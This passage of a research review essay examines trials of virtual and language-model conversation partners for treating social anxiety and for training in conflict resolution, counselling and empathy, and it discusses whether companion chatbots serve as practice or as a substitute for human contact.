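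The numbers are invented and the model is crude. For instance, it can't explain why fear returns with time alone. People also don't discount virtual characters as completely as they do in the model. *Exposure to virtual social interactions in the treatment of social anxiety disorder* (Kampmann, Emmelkamp and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which virtual conversations made people more socially anxious.

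Anxious people also expect several different things to go wrong. Practice with an agent can disprove predictions about oneself quite well, such as "I'll go blank" or "I won't be able to stand it", but it can't disprove "She'll think I'm boring", which is about another person's mind. If the account is right, virtual practice should help people speak up and avoid social situations less, but do less for their fear of being judged.

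### The first comparison

Anderson, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Virtual reality exposure therapy for social anxiety disorder*, ran the first randomised trial comparing virtual with real-life exposure for this disorder. The 97 participants, who mainly feared public speaking, received eight sessions of virtual exposure, eight sessions of group exposure, or a place on a waiting list.

Each treatment beat the waiting list on all but one measure. For virtual exposure, the exception was fear of negative evaluation, the patients' own rating of how much they fear other people's judgement. For group exposure, it was how long patients spoke in a speech test given before and after treatment. Twelve months later, patients were still better than at the start, and the two treatments did not differ significantly on any measure at any time.

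The two exceptions would make sense if virtual audiences teach people to keep talking but not to stop fearing judgement. However, a trial with roughly 30 people per group can easily miss a real difference, and Anderson and colleagues call for a larger trial. The virtual treatment also involved little conversation beyond answering the audience's questions.

### Spoken conversations in Amsterdam

Kampmann and colleagues wanted to test conversation itself. They randomly assigned 60 adults with a range of social fears to virtual exposure, real-life exposure or a waiting list, 20 in each group. Both treatments had ten sessions, seven of which included an hour of exposure. To measure the effect of exposure alone, they left out cognitive therapy, in which patient and therapist examine the patient's beliefs directly. They also set no homework.

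In the virtual treatment, patients wore a headset and spoke aloud with virtual people in situations such as returning clothes to a shop, talking to a stranger, a job interview and a blind date. The therapist sat behind a one-way mirror and steered the dialogue. The therapist could also make the virtual person friendly or unfriendly and change their gaze, but the characters had no facial expressions. Patients in the other treatment went to supermarkets, cafés and underground stations near the clinic, or practised in their own surroundings.

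The main measure was the Liebowitz scale, a questionnaire on fear and avoidance that runs from 0 to 144.

| Measure | Group | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liebowitz scale | Virtual | 73.0 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| | Real life | 69.2 | 39.2 | 29.9 |
| | Waiting list | 64.4 | 58.0 | – |
| Fear of negative evaluation | Virtual | 41.1 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| | Real life | 38.5 | 24.7 | 20.0 |
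| | Waiting list | 37.4 | 36.4 | – |

Virtual exposure reduced social anxiety more than waiting did, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, but real-life exposure had about twice the effect (1.14). Only real-life exposure significantly reduced fear of negative evaluation. The virtual group's scores on that measure also fell somewhat, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

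The virtual treatment looks weaker under a stricter count, which includes only people who improved reliably (by more than measurement error would explain) on at least one of these two questionnaires. Nine of 19 people did so in the virtual group, nine of 18 on the waiting list and 14 of 18 in the real-life group. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

Patients also gave a speech of up to five minutes to a camera and a two-person jury, on a subject such as nuclear power or euthanasia, and could stop whenever they liked. The average speech lengthened from 220 to 248 seconds in the virtual group and from 222 to 270 in the real-life group, but shortened from 253 to 224 in the waiting group. Both treatment groups improved more than the waiting group, with no significant difference between the two treatments. Two judges who did not know which group each patient was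 in also rated the quality of the speeches. Only the real-life group improved more than the waiting group on quality, although the comparison between the two treatments was inconclusive (p = 0.09).

Virtual practice helped patients stay in front of a real jury, which is some evidence of transfer. But about half of its advantage over the waiting list came from the waiting group giving up sooner the second time.

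The paper's abstract states that only the virtual group's improvement in perceived stress was still significant at three months. This seems to mean that the virtual group had fallen behind the real-life group, not that its other gains had vanished. The follow-up analysis tested the virtual group's change only against the real-life group's, and the virtual group's average on the Liebowitz scale rose by only two points after treatment ended.

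The virtual group fell behind because the real-life group kept improving, by another nine points, without further therapy. Perhaps the real-life patients had learned something they could keep using in the same supermarkets and cafés. This is only a guess, because the researchers did not record how much either group practised after treatment.

### The opposite result in Quebec

Bouchard, Dumoulin and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual reality compared with in vivo exposure*, assigned 17 adults to therapy with virtual exposure, 22 to the same therapy with real-life exposure and 20 to a waiting list. Both treatments had 14 weekly sessions. The first six covered cognitive therapy, such as questioning the belief that one must never make a mistake in front of others, and exposure started in the seventh.

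The virtual scenes included a job interview, unfriendly neighbours and a pushy shop assistant. The therapist triggered the characters' prepared replies. Real-life exercises were often deliberately embarrassing, such as wearing odd socks in public, making improper requests in shops or giving an awkward speech to the staff.

Here the virtual group improved more than the real-life group on the Liebowitz scale. Its score fell from 85.1 before treatment to 51.8 afterwards and was 51.4 six months later. The real-life group's score fell from 74.9 to 56.0 and was 56.6 six months later, while the waiting group's stayed at about 79. Thirteen of the 17 patients in the virtual group improved reliably, as did 15 of the 22 in the real-life group and six of the 20 on the waiting list.

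Scores for fear of negative evaluation, on a different version of the questionnaire, fell from 25.6 to 18.1 with virtual exposure and from 23.6 to 18.9 with real-life exposure. The two treatments did not differ significantly on this measure or on the speech test, in which three assessors who did not know which group each patient was in rated speeches of up to six minutes. The virtual group's average rating rose from 5.9 to 8.4, the real-life group's from 5.4 to 8.5 and the waiting group's from 6.9 to 7.3.

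### Why the two trials disagree

Part of the virtual group's lead in Quebec comes from its starting score, which was ten points above the real-life group's. After treatment the groups were only four points apart, and a simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.6. The same test on the Amsterdam scores, where the gap was 16.5 points, gives about 0.03. The evidence that facing real people worked better in Amsterdam is therefore stronger than the evidence that facing virtual people worked better in Quebec.

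The two virtual groups also finished within four points of each other, at 55.7 and 51.8, while the real-life groups finished almost 17 points apart. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it raises the question of why real-life exposure helped so much less in Quebec, as well as why virtual exposure helped more.

One likely reason is that patients in Amsterdam had up to seven hours of exposure, while those in Quebec had at most four, with 20 to 30 minutes in each of eight sessions. Bouchard and colleagues kept exposure short to limit the nausea that headsets can cause, and applied the same limit to patients without headsets. Half an hour is enough for a virtual job interview, but a patient who has to walk to a coffee shop, work up the courage and speak to someone may get only one attempt.

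Bouchard and colleagues stress differences in the virtual treatment. Their patients had learned to question their beliefs before they met a virtual person, so they may have benefited more from the meeting. This probably helps explain why fear of negative evaluation fell in Quebec, since cognitive therapy addresses that fear directly. But it can't be the whole explanation. Kampmann and colleagues point out that the virtual treatment in Anderson's trial also had cognitive elements and still didn't reduce the fear significantly.

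They also suspect that the one-way mirror in Amsterdam weakened the bond between patient and therapist. In their own trial, patients who rated this bond highly at the seventh session improved more in both treatments. But patients who already felt better by then may have rated the bond more generously.

Kampmann and colleagues add that a patient in a headset can always think, "the virtual social world is not real". Their characters had blank faces and a limited set of lines, so the conversations had less of the uncertainty that socially anxious people fear in real ones. The patients who practised in real life also did so in more places, chosen to match their own fears. Kampmann and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is a flaw in the comparison, but according to the inhibitory learning account it is also one of the main advantages of practising in real life.

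Reviews have not settled whether virtual exposure works as well as real-life exposure for social anxiety. Wechsler and colleagues pooled trials that gave equal amounts of each. They found no significant difference for agoraphobia or for phobias of things like heights and spiders, but a medium-sized advantage for real-life exposure in social phobia (g = −0.50). This may be because a virtual drop looks like a real one, but a virtual person can't judge the patient, which is what socially anxious people fear. However, the figure is an average of only three trials with very different results.

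In *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, Ghorayeb, Kalahasthi and Hosseini-Kamkar (2026) reviewed 41 trials and concluded that virtual exposure is generally as effective as real-life exposure for social anxiety. Their table lists the Amsterdam trial as showing "equivalent improvements in social anxiety", but real-life exposure did better on that trial's main measure, so the review's conclusion is too favourable to virtual exposure.

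### Filmed people in Denmark

Two Danish trials replaced animated characters with 360-degree video of actors. This solves the problem of blank faces but makes conversation harder, because the actors can only say the lines they recorded.

*Virtual reality-based exposure with 360° video as part of cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) reports a trial in Southern Denmark with 51 of a planned 90 adults. Patients had ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which combines work on beliefs with exposure. One group did the exposure with filmed people, another did it in real life, and a third relaxed by watching dolphins in a headset. The filmed scenes were a workplace canteen, a bus ride and a job interview. The therapist started each clip at a suitable moment, so that the interviewer seemed to wait for the patient's answer.

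At the end of treatment, patients who had therapy with filmed people scored 11.5 points lower than the relaxation group on an 80-point scale of social interaction anxiety (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.2). But the relaxation group had only five sessions and no cognitive therapy, so the result shows that the whole course of therapy worked but gives little evidence of what the filmed people added.

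The two therapy groups ended 3.6 points apart, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18), and the virtual group's gain lasted for six months. The researchers regret relying on questionnaires without a behavioural test. They also excluded people who reported an autism diagnosis, as trials of this kind often do, so the results may not apply to autistic people with social anxiety.

The larger trial, SoREAL, took place in ordinary psychiatric clinics. Arnfred (2025), in *Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Virtual Reality Exposure Versus In-Vivo Exposure*, reports that the trial planned for 302 patients and recruited 177, of whom 150 had social anxiety disorder and the rest had agoraphobia. Both treatments consisted of 14 weekly group sessions. Among the patients with social anxiety, clinicians' ratings on the Liebowitz scale fell from 89.5 to 69.0 with virtual exposure and from 87.1 to 71.0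 with real-life exposure. A year after the start, the ratings were 66.5 with virtual exposure and 68.2 with real-life exposure.

These scores are almost identical, but they do not show that the treatments are equally good. About a third of patients had no main score after treatment, and almost half had none at one year. Patients in the virtual groups also had homework with real people. The treatments were supposed to differ in their exposure sessions, but patients did far less exposure than the 360 minutes the manuals specified, averaging 85 minutes in the virtual groups and 121 in the others.

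The clinics eventually withdrew. Staff reported that patients found it distressing to wear a headset in a room full of other patients, and that the films could not expose them to conversation, which many of them feared. Arnfred suggests characters run by language models as one solution.

### What patients did with real people

The behavioural tests in the Anderson, Kampmann and Bouchard trials were all speeches. Kampmann and colleagues chose a speech because public speaking is the most common social fear. But their patients had practised with a virtual date and a virtual stranger, and were not observed talking to a real person in either situation. A speech to a jury is level 2 evidence, and it leaves out the listening and replying that make conversation hard to predict.

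The only evidence about daily life comes from patients' questionnaires and, in SoREAL, clinicians' ratings based on interviews. Questionnaires may be better evidence for social anxiety than for social skills, because patients can report their fear, which observers can't see. The Southern Denmark researchers cite a study in which questionnaires predicted everyday social anxiety better than behavioural tests did, though patients also reported the everyday anxiety themselves.

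The practical case for virtual people is easier to make. Therapists in Quebec rated the cost and effort of exposure at 15 out of 66 with virtual people and 24 with real ones, and the Southern Denmark trial found a difference in the same direction. This matters because therapists often skip exposure altogether. A German survey cited in the Danish paper found that fewer than half of cognitive behavioural therapists in hospitals used it for anxiety disorders. (Stéphane Bouchard worked on both trials and part-owns a company that makes virtual environments, though not the ones they used.)

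The evidence is less clear on whether patients are more willing to stay in virtual treatment. In Southern Denmark, 16% of the virtual group dropped out, compared with 38% of the real-life group. In Amsterdam, 25% of the virtual group dropped out, compared with 15% of the real-life group. People with phobias of things like spiders refuse virtual exposure less often than real exposure, so virtual people may be most useful for getting frightened patients to start treatment.

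### From a therapist's puppet to a language model

In Amsterdam, Quebec and Southern Denmark, a therapist controlled the virtual people, so the patient was in a sense talking to a human being with a limited script, as children are when a hidden adult controls a NAO robot. An anxious person who practises alone at home does so without the therapist or the script.

Zainal, Kim, Lacey and their colleagues have tested self-guided virtual exposure. Zainal's eight-session programme, which used filmed scenes, reduced symptoms more than a waiting list did. According to Ghorayeb and colleagues, Kim's home training reduced anxiety and avoidance compared with a waiting list, but a single virtual session tested by Moldovan and colleagues did no better than waiting. People can evidently benefit without a therapist in the room, though Zainal and Kim compared their programmes only with waiting lists. None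 of these results shows what would happen if the virtual people could hold a free conversation.

In 2016, Kampmann and colleagues called for longer and more flexible dialogues, because a partner who can say anything is less predictable and so closer to what patients fear. Language models can now provide such dialogues cheaply, but patients still know they are not talking to a person.

VChatter is an exposure tool for social anxiety in which one agent plans the exercises and others play the people in them. Ten people used it for six days in a study without a control group. Eight preferred its conversations to real ones.

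That preference could be a good or a bad sign. People who avoid all conversation need somewhere to begin, and they won't begin with something they dread. But if the users found the conversations pleasant because nobody could judge them, they may have been avoiding what they needed to face. A six-day study can't show whether they went on to talk to more people or whether the tool became a comfortable alternative. The same worry arises when anxious people turn to companion apps. It would have helped to ask the eight users whether they had started any real conversations that week.

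ImaginalExpoBot, tested with 19 users in 2026, writes scripts for imaginal exposure, in which a person pictures the feared situation instead of entering it. This isn't rehearsal in the usual sense, because the user has no partner to talk to. But a script can describe things going wrong, such as a silence after a joke or a date who leaves early, while most chatbots respond too politely to create such moments. However, imagined scenes feel unreal to some people.

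Researchers tested the chatbot Kai in a 2026 trial, but they measured general symptoms rather than social behaviour. Someone can feel less anxious after weeks of talking to a chatbot and still avoid other people. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether exposure to a language-model partner changes how socially anxious people behave with others.

### When practice becomes protection

A safety behaviour is something an anxious person does to feel protected in a situation they fear. At a party, they may hold a glass tightly so that nobody sees their hand shake, or plan each sentence before saying it. If the party goes well, they still believe it would have gone badly without these precautions.

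In the Rescorla–Wagner example, a safety behaviour, like the headset, lowers the expected harm, so the absence of harm is no surprise. However, Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, found mixed results across studies, although safety behaviours generally tended to interfere with exposure. They advise therapists to fade out these behaviours, which leaves room for some protection at the beginning.

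Text chat with an agent has at least one such protection built in, because users can take as long as they like to reply. An anxious person may spend four minutes and three drafts answering "How was your weekend?" When the agent replies warmly, they may conclude that they can talk about their weekend, or only that they can do so with time to redraft. Only the first conclusion would help them talk to someone at a bus stop, where they would have to answer right away.

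A gentle partner creates the same ambiguity. Language models usually give patient, interested and forgiving replies, so a user can credit every success to the partner. The therapists in Amsterdam could make a character unfriendly, and those in Quebec could send a patient to meet hostile neighbours. A chatbot can also play a bored or impatient stranger, but a user who practises alone has to choose to face that stranger, and avoiding such people is the problem they need help with.

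Neither feature is always a safety behaviour. Unlimited time may simply be an easy first step for somebody who has avoided all small talk for years, or it may let an autistic user think at their own speed, with no fear involved. The user's purpose matters because the National Social Anxiety Center's *Safety Behavior Fading for Social Anxiety* defines safety behaviours as anything a person does to avoid, escape or minimise a feared outcome. A designer could therefore ask users what they think would happen if they had to answer within five seconds. A user who says "I'd need to concentrate more" just prefers to have more time, but one who says "They'd realise there's something wrong with me" is making a prediction that they should test.

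A tool could test this by removing the protection in steps. It might allow unlimited time to reply in the first week and ten seconds in the second, then switch from text to speech, and then have the agent interrupt, seem uninterested or say no. Before each exercise, the user would write down what they expected to go wrong. The small-talk robot Jibo already gradually reduces its hints.

The last step has to involve people. The center's article describes a 2025 randomised trial in which Zech and colleagues had people with social anxiety monitor their own safety behaviours to phase them out. Part of the rationale was that the corrective learning happens outside the therapist's office. An agent could help by setting a small task, such as asking a shop assistant a question, and afterwards discussing how the result compared with what the person had predicted. The agent would handle the homework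 and leave the conversation to people, which reverses the usual arrangement in social skills training.

Rehearsal can itself become a safety behaviour. A person who doesn't know how to ask for a refund should practise asking, but someone who already knows how and still rehearses every phone call with a chatbot may come to believe that the calls go well only because of the chatbot. These two kinds of rehearsal look the same from the outside. One way to tell them apart is for the person to write down what they expect to go wrong, then make an unimportant call without rehearsing.

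## Practice with and without feedback in conflict and counselling training

Most participants in the randomised trials of role-play with language models were neither autistic nor clinically anxious. The researchers recruited online workers, students and trainee counsellors without selecting for either condition, so the results are only indirect evidence about autistic or clinically anxious people.

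The trials are still useful because they vary whether users get feedback. Noora and VR-JIT always comment on the user's answers, so their trials can't show whether the comments matter. The MACH trial suggested that feedback does matter, since students who practised without its measurements did not improve. In several newer trials, one group practised with a simulated partner and another group did the same practice with feedback.

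### An opponent who stays angry long enough

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of the same name for practising arguments by text. The user picks a dispute, such as a quarrel over an undercooked meal, and GPT-4 plays the other side.

The program uses a theory from conflict research that sorts what people say in a dispute by whether they appeal to interests (what each side wants or needs), rights (rules and norms) or power (threats). Threats tend to provoke more threats, so the theory recommends talking about interests where possible. The full list of eight strategies includes four that count as cooperative (interests, positive expectations, proposals and concessions), two as competitive (rights and power) and two as neutral (facts and procedural remarks).

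In one scenario, the user is a complaints clerk in a department store. A customer called Casey has used a blender for over a week, thinks it is no good and wants a refund, but the store has already overspent its weekly refund budget. Suppose Casey opens with "Give me my money back or I'll get your manager." The program asks the user to name Casey's strategy, which is power. The user then types, "There's no need to take that tone with me."

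GPT-4 classifies this reply as power too and writes alternatives that use other strategies. One might be "You need a blender that works. What went wrong with this one?" A fast-forward button shows Casey's likely answer to each version. The scolding leads to a threat of a bad review, and the question leads to a complaint about the motor. Each version also gets a score for how likely it is to calm the argument. The clerk sends one version, and the argument continues.

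Sending a ready-made alternative requires as little memory as choosing an answer for Molly Porter in VR-JIT, but the user has at least tried to write a reply first.

GPT-4 also picks a strategy for Casey before writing each reply. This step and a running score of how heated the argument is keep Casey angry for a believable length of time. When the researchers only asked GPT-4 to play an angry person, it started offering solutions within a few messages, even if the user had offered none. (Companion chatbots often have a similar tendency to agree.) A version with the score but no strategies stayed angry whatever the user tried. Two of the researchers, who did not know which version had produced each reply, ranked the full version most realistic.

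The labels are less reliable. On 100 test messages, GPT-4 named the right strategy 82% of the time on average, but it recognised only 66% of the appeals to interests, the strategy users most need to learn. It mistook most of the others for positive expectations, which are also cooperative, so these errors would rarely lead users to make threats. The researchers wrote the test messages to fit particular strategies, so real users' messages may be harder to classify.

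### Arguing with a person

Shaikh and colleagues tested the program with 40 online workers. All of them could watch a four-minute lecture on the strategies and read a summary, and half also practised with Rehearsal. The training lasted 25 minutes at most.

Each participant then had an argument by text with one of the researchers, who played a boss annoyed at an employee for turning down a promotion. The participants knew they were talking to a real person. They had not seen this scenario before and got no help, and the researcher did not know who had practised. Each side sent ten messages.

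| Average number of uses per conversation | Lecture only | Lecture and Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | about 0 |

The paper reports that practice reduced competitive strategies by 67%, but the study didn't have participants argue before the training, so this is a difference between the groups, not a measured reduction. The researchers also tested each of the eight strategies separately. The differences in interests and proposals would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, but those in power (p = 0.028) and rights (p = 0.043) would not. The evidence that practice makes people more cooperative is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less threatening.

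This is level 2 evidence. The researcher who played the human opponent behaved much like the software, opening with a hostile message, answering threats with threats and giving way after repeated cooperation. A real boss might not give way at all. Answering threats with threats could also magnify a small difference between the groups, because a participant who made one early threat got one back and had more reason to make another.

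The lecture group did not practise at all, so the trial can't show whether the benefit came from the arguing, the alternatives, the labels or just the extra time spent on the subject. The researchers also counted strategies without reporting whether the arguments ended well, and they did not test anyone again later.

In a quiz on the strategies, the Rehearsal group scored 13.8 out of 20 and the lecture group 11.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rehearsal more clearly improved what people did than what they knew. One participant from the lecture group found it "easy to read about conflict-resolution strategies, but a lot harder to implement" them. In the human-led training that Gates and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, people reported learning much more about skilled behaviour than they put into practice.

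In a questionnaire after the final argument, the Rehearsal group rated themselves as more inclined to force their view on others, and less inclined to yield, than the lecture group did, even though they had used power about a third as often. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that practice had made participants better at noticing their own threats. Researchers who relied on this questionnaire might have concluded that the program made people more aggressive.

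Two people in the Rehearsal group appealed to interests only once, although both did fairly well on the quiz. One of them said they were "stubborn by nature" and did not want a rude person to win.

### Ninety-four novice counsellors

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared practice alone with practice plus feedback. They recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain who had studied subjects such as psychology or social work and had less than a year of counselling experience.

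Each person had three text conversations with simulated clients in a single 75-minute session. The first, with a man who felt lonely after the holidays, measured their initial skills. The second was 20 minutes of practice with a veteran who wanted to see his children again. The third, with a young adult who had family problems, was the final test.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, could get feedback on every message they sent while practising, and the other half practised without it. A second language model, trained on experts' comments on real peer-support conversations, generated the feedback. It pointed out strengths and weaknesses, explained them and suggested a better reply.

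Software then calculated the share of each person's messages that used a skill well or, for suggestions, the share that used them badly. The table shows the percentage-point change in these shares from the first conversation to the third.

| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice and feedback | p for the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 0.001 |
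| Strong reflections (restating what the client said) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 0.32 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 0.30 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.91 |

The trial by Louie and colleagues shows an effect of feedback on empathy only, and that effect is large, at 0.72 standard deviations. They conclude that practice alone was not enough and that feedback led to better reflections and questions. Reflections and questions both improved significantly only in the feedback group, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly.

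The final test used a simulated client and automatic scoring, so it reaches only level 1. The researchers also trained the scoring software largely on the same collection of expert comments as the feedback model, so a participant who picked up the feedback model's phrasing would tend to score well even if a real client would not have felt better understood.

Some participants doubted the feedback. One, who got suggestions for improving six of seven replies, said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI," and worried about becoming a "generic text counselor". Another, who had experience with substance abuse, thought the advice on the veteran focused on empathy when the safety of his children should have come first. As with Noora, learners had to decide for themselves when to ignore the feedback.

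### The clerk without the feedback

Suppose the clerk argues with Casey again, but without labels, alternatives or a fast-forward button. The clerk scolds Casey, and Casey threatens to leave a bad review. What the clerk learns now depends on how Casey behaves.

If Casey, the simulated customer, stays angry after being scolded, the clerk may try something else, or may decide that some customers are impossible and scold the next one too. If Casey backs down, as GPT-4 tended to do when the researchers simply asked it to play an angry person, the clerk has practised scolding and seen it work. The clerk might also ask, by chance, what was wrong with the blender, but if the designers have made Casey furious whatever anyone says, the clerk has no reason to ask such a question again.

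The simulated clients' reactions may similarly have shaped how the counsellors replied, which is one explanation Louie and colleagues offer. The researchers had instructed the clients to resist suggestions, and poor suggestions became less common in both groups. The clients did not respond differently to empathy, and empathy declined in the group without feedback. If this explanation is right, a partner's reactions can discourage bad replies without coaching, but they can also discourage good ones.

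The group without feedback also became more confident in their listening and questioning (p = 0.004), although neither their reflections nor their questions had clearly improved. Afterwards, 48% of them thought they had made good use of suggestions, compared with 14% of the feedback group. Some said they kept rewording the same solution to persuade the client. This is the best evidence for the argument that practice alone can reinforce bad habits, since these people were practising what they already did and feeling better about it.

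The fall in empathy among people who practised without feedback is still weak evidence that practice does harm. Louie and colleagues point out that the third client was less open about feelings than the earlier ones, which may have led people to ask for information instead of showing empathy. Both groups met the same client, so this doesn't explain the gap between them, but it could explain why empathy fell without feedback. A group that took both tests without practising in between would have helped to show whether the practice or the change of client caused the fall.

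### A larger trial and a 92-second alternative

In a much larger trial, practice without feedback neither helped nor hurt much. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 American adults each hold three four-minute text conversations in which they comforted a language model playing people with troubles such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Between conversations, participants got no feedback, two short videos by a human coach, personal feedback from an AI coach, or both.

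Without feedback, 2.9% of people improved by more than measurement error would explain, and 1.6% got worse. With the AI coach, 21.6% improved, and with both kinds of help, 26.3% did. So most people didn't measurably change without feedback, though 12 minutes of conversation is hardly long enough to form a bad habit.

The videos lasted 92 seconds in total and were the same for everyone. They raised the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.98 for the AI coach, and reduced unwanted advice about as much as the coach did. Much of the apparent benefit of personal feedback may therefore come from being told what a good reply contains, which could also explain Noora's results.

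A language model scored the conversations on the six behaviours that the coach taught, such as encouraging the other person to say more. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to read pairs of conversations and choose the more empathetic one. When the scores were far apart, these readers usually chose the conversation with the higher score. Kumar and colleagues state that the average gain from the coach would lead readers to prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. But their own statistical model gives about 58% for a gain of that size, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The readers were also judging transcripts of conversations in which no human received the empathy.

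Participants were poor judges of their own performance. They reported showing "quite a bit" or "very much" understanding in 87% of conversations, while the language model rated them as showing it effectively in only 9%. The model's standard may have been too high, but the two sets of ratings were also almost unrelated, so a more lenient standard would not have made them agree. This finding, like the questionnaire in the Rehearsal trial, is a reason to distrust studies of social skills that rely on self-ratings.

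*FaciliTrain* (2026) reports a controlled pilot of a program for people learning to lead group discussions. Participants picked up techniques about equally well whether they received AI feedback or practised on their own. A pilot can easily miss a real difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that every skill requires feedback.

### Feedback that learners like

Louie's team later tested its counselling program in a doctoral course, where 25 students practised by voice for five weeks. After each conversation, the program randomly selected one of four review activities, some of which included AI feedback. Students reflected on single replies in some activities and on the whole conversation in others. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) found in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* that students rated AI feedback with reflection on single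 replies as the most useful, at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the simplest activity.

The ratings alone would have made the students' favourite activity look like a clear success, but in the conversation after it, the share of messages with strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower than after the plainest activity (95% confidence interval 1 to 25). The researchers suggest that students were trying out techniques that the software did not measure, which is plausible in an advanced course. A software fault also affected many of the sessions with the plainest activity, so the comparison is unreliable.

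The students' use of the feedback is more encouraging. They changed their reply in 15 of the 17 cases where they reconsidered it alongside an AI alternative, and in five of the ten cases where they had no alternative. In ten of the 15, they combined the alternative with their own words, and in the other five they copied it. Noora could also ask users to revise their answer after they read its model answer.

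A realistic partner does not guarantee learning either. The 94 novice counsellors rated the simulated clients above 6 out of 7 for authenticity, including those who practised alone and showed less empathy afterwards. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a language model to a simulated bullied child used to train helpline volunteers. Their 37 participants found the new version more believable than the scripted one, but the study did not measure whether they became better at helping the child.

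Six participants in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) rejected the idea of rehearsing with an AI. One said that if you go into "fight or flight mode" in the real conversation, "no AI can predict that." Most of the feedback described here is about wording, so it does little to help someone who knows what to say to Casey but panics.

### From a chatbot to virtual reality and back

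People also have to use what they learn in a different form from the one they practised, such as speaking after weeks of typing. King, Flores and colleagues tested this in a trial published in October 2026 as *Comparing Text-Based and Virtual Reality–Based Approaches for AI-Enhanced Instruction*. The skill was functional communication training, in which an adult teaches a child with a developmental disability to ask for what they want instead of, say, hitting someone. The child might learn to say "I want a break" when schoolwork gets too hard.

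The program is meant for teachers and other practitioners, but the participants were 23 university students, over half of them from outside education. Everyone watched two short videos. Eleven students then practised by typing to a chatbot that played the child, describing their gestures in words. The other 12 practised in a headset, where they spoke to a virtual child and made the gestures themselves. Both groups got on-screen hints and corrections, so the trial compares the two formats, not practice with and without feedback.

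Before and after training, all the students took one test in virtual reality and one by text. Each test had 18 steps. Both groups got between 11% and 15% of the steps right on each test at the start. Their average scores after training were:

| Practice format | Test in virtual reality | Test by text |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 70% | 82% |
| Virtual reality | 80% | 63% |

The chatbot group did significantly better on the text test (p = 0.049), but the difference on the virtual reality test was not significant (p = 0.43). King and colleagues see a possible advantage for chatbots, since students who had only typed the procedure could also carry it out with speech and movement, but they warn that the sample is small. The averages look more balanced than the p-values because each group did better in the format it had practised, by about 13 points for the chatbot group and 17 for the virtual reality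 group. With 11 or 12 people in each group, the trial can't show whether those two gaps really differ.

The scoring probably made the gaps look larger. Each test ended at the first mistake and all remaining steps counted as wrong, so a student who made an early mistake scored very low even if they knew the rest. The chatbot group had also tried the headset in a tutorial that included some of the necessary movements, such as taking the virtual child's hand, which may have made the switch to virtual reality easier. The observers who scored the tests knew which training each student had received.

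Most of what the students learned carried over to the other format, which is encouraging for inexpensive text-based practice. But the virtual child in the headset and the one in the text version followed the same procedure in the same order, and both tests were level 1. King and colleagues did not test the students with a real child, who might ignore the prompt, ask for something else or start crying.

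## Companion chatbots as unplanned practice or as a substitute for people

People also practise conversation, often without planning to, on companion chatbots such as Replika, Character.AI and Paradot, which are designed to offer friendship, romance or company rather than to teach. Scientific American describes one user, Elías López, an autistic data analyst who works night shifts and rarely talks to his colleagues. He calls Paradot "like a training ground where I can feel safe" and believes it has made him more confident with people.

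### How a companion differs from a trainer

Unlike Noora, which teaches one skill over a fixed period, a companion app has no target skill or end date. It therefore can't tell users how well a conversation went, and they may continue for years. It is also available when friends are asleep, and it seldom disagrees. López complains that the characters on Paradot "say 'yes' to everything".

A company that sells subscriptions to a companion chatbot also has a reason to keep its users talking, whereas the makers of an interview trainer lose little when a user finds a job and stops using it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT.

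Still, companion chatbots offer practice that Noora's designers deliberately left out. Users can pick the topic, ask follow-up questions and get answers, and they can do this for hours.

### What each hypothesis predicts

One hypothesis is that talking to a companion chatbot builds confidence for talking to people. López discussed being autistic with his Paradot characters, and then found that people reacted much better to the news than he had feared. If his experience is typical, people who are given a companion chatbot should see others more, or enjoy their company more, than similar people without one. They should also need the app less over time.

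The other hypothesis is substitution, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. It predicts less human contact and steady or growing use of the app.

Researchers most often measure loneliness, but a drop in loneliness could result from either practice or substitution. A companion chatbot might help someone make friends, or it might make an evening alone more bearable. Counting users' conversations with other people would be more informative.

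### Why a survey of 16,000 people can't decide

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier.

A link between loneliness and using AI friends could arise because AI friends make people lonely, because lonely people look for AI friends, or because something else, such as moving to a new town, causes both. The gap in loneliness between users and non-users can be large even if AI has no effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them use an AI friend, compared with a quarter of the other 800. A third of users would then be lonely, compared with a seventh of non-users.

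| | AI friend | No AI friend |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 200 | 600 |
| Share who are lonely | 33% | 14% |

The users are more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the AI had no effect on their loneliness. Even if it had cured the loneliness of 20 users, 27% of users would still be lonely, and comparing them with non-users would make a helpful product look harmful.

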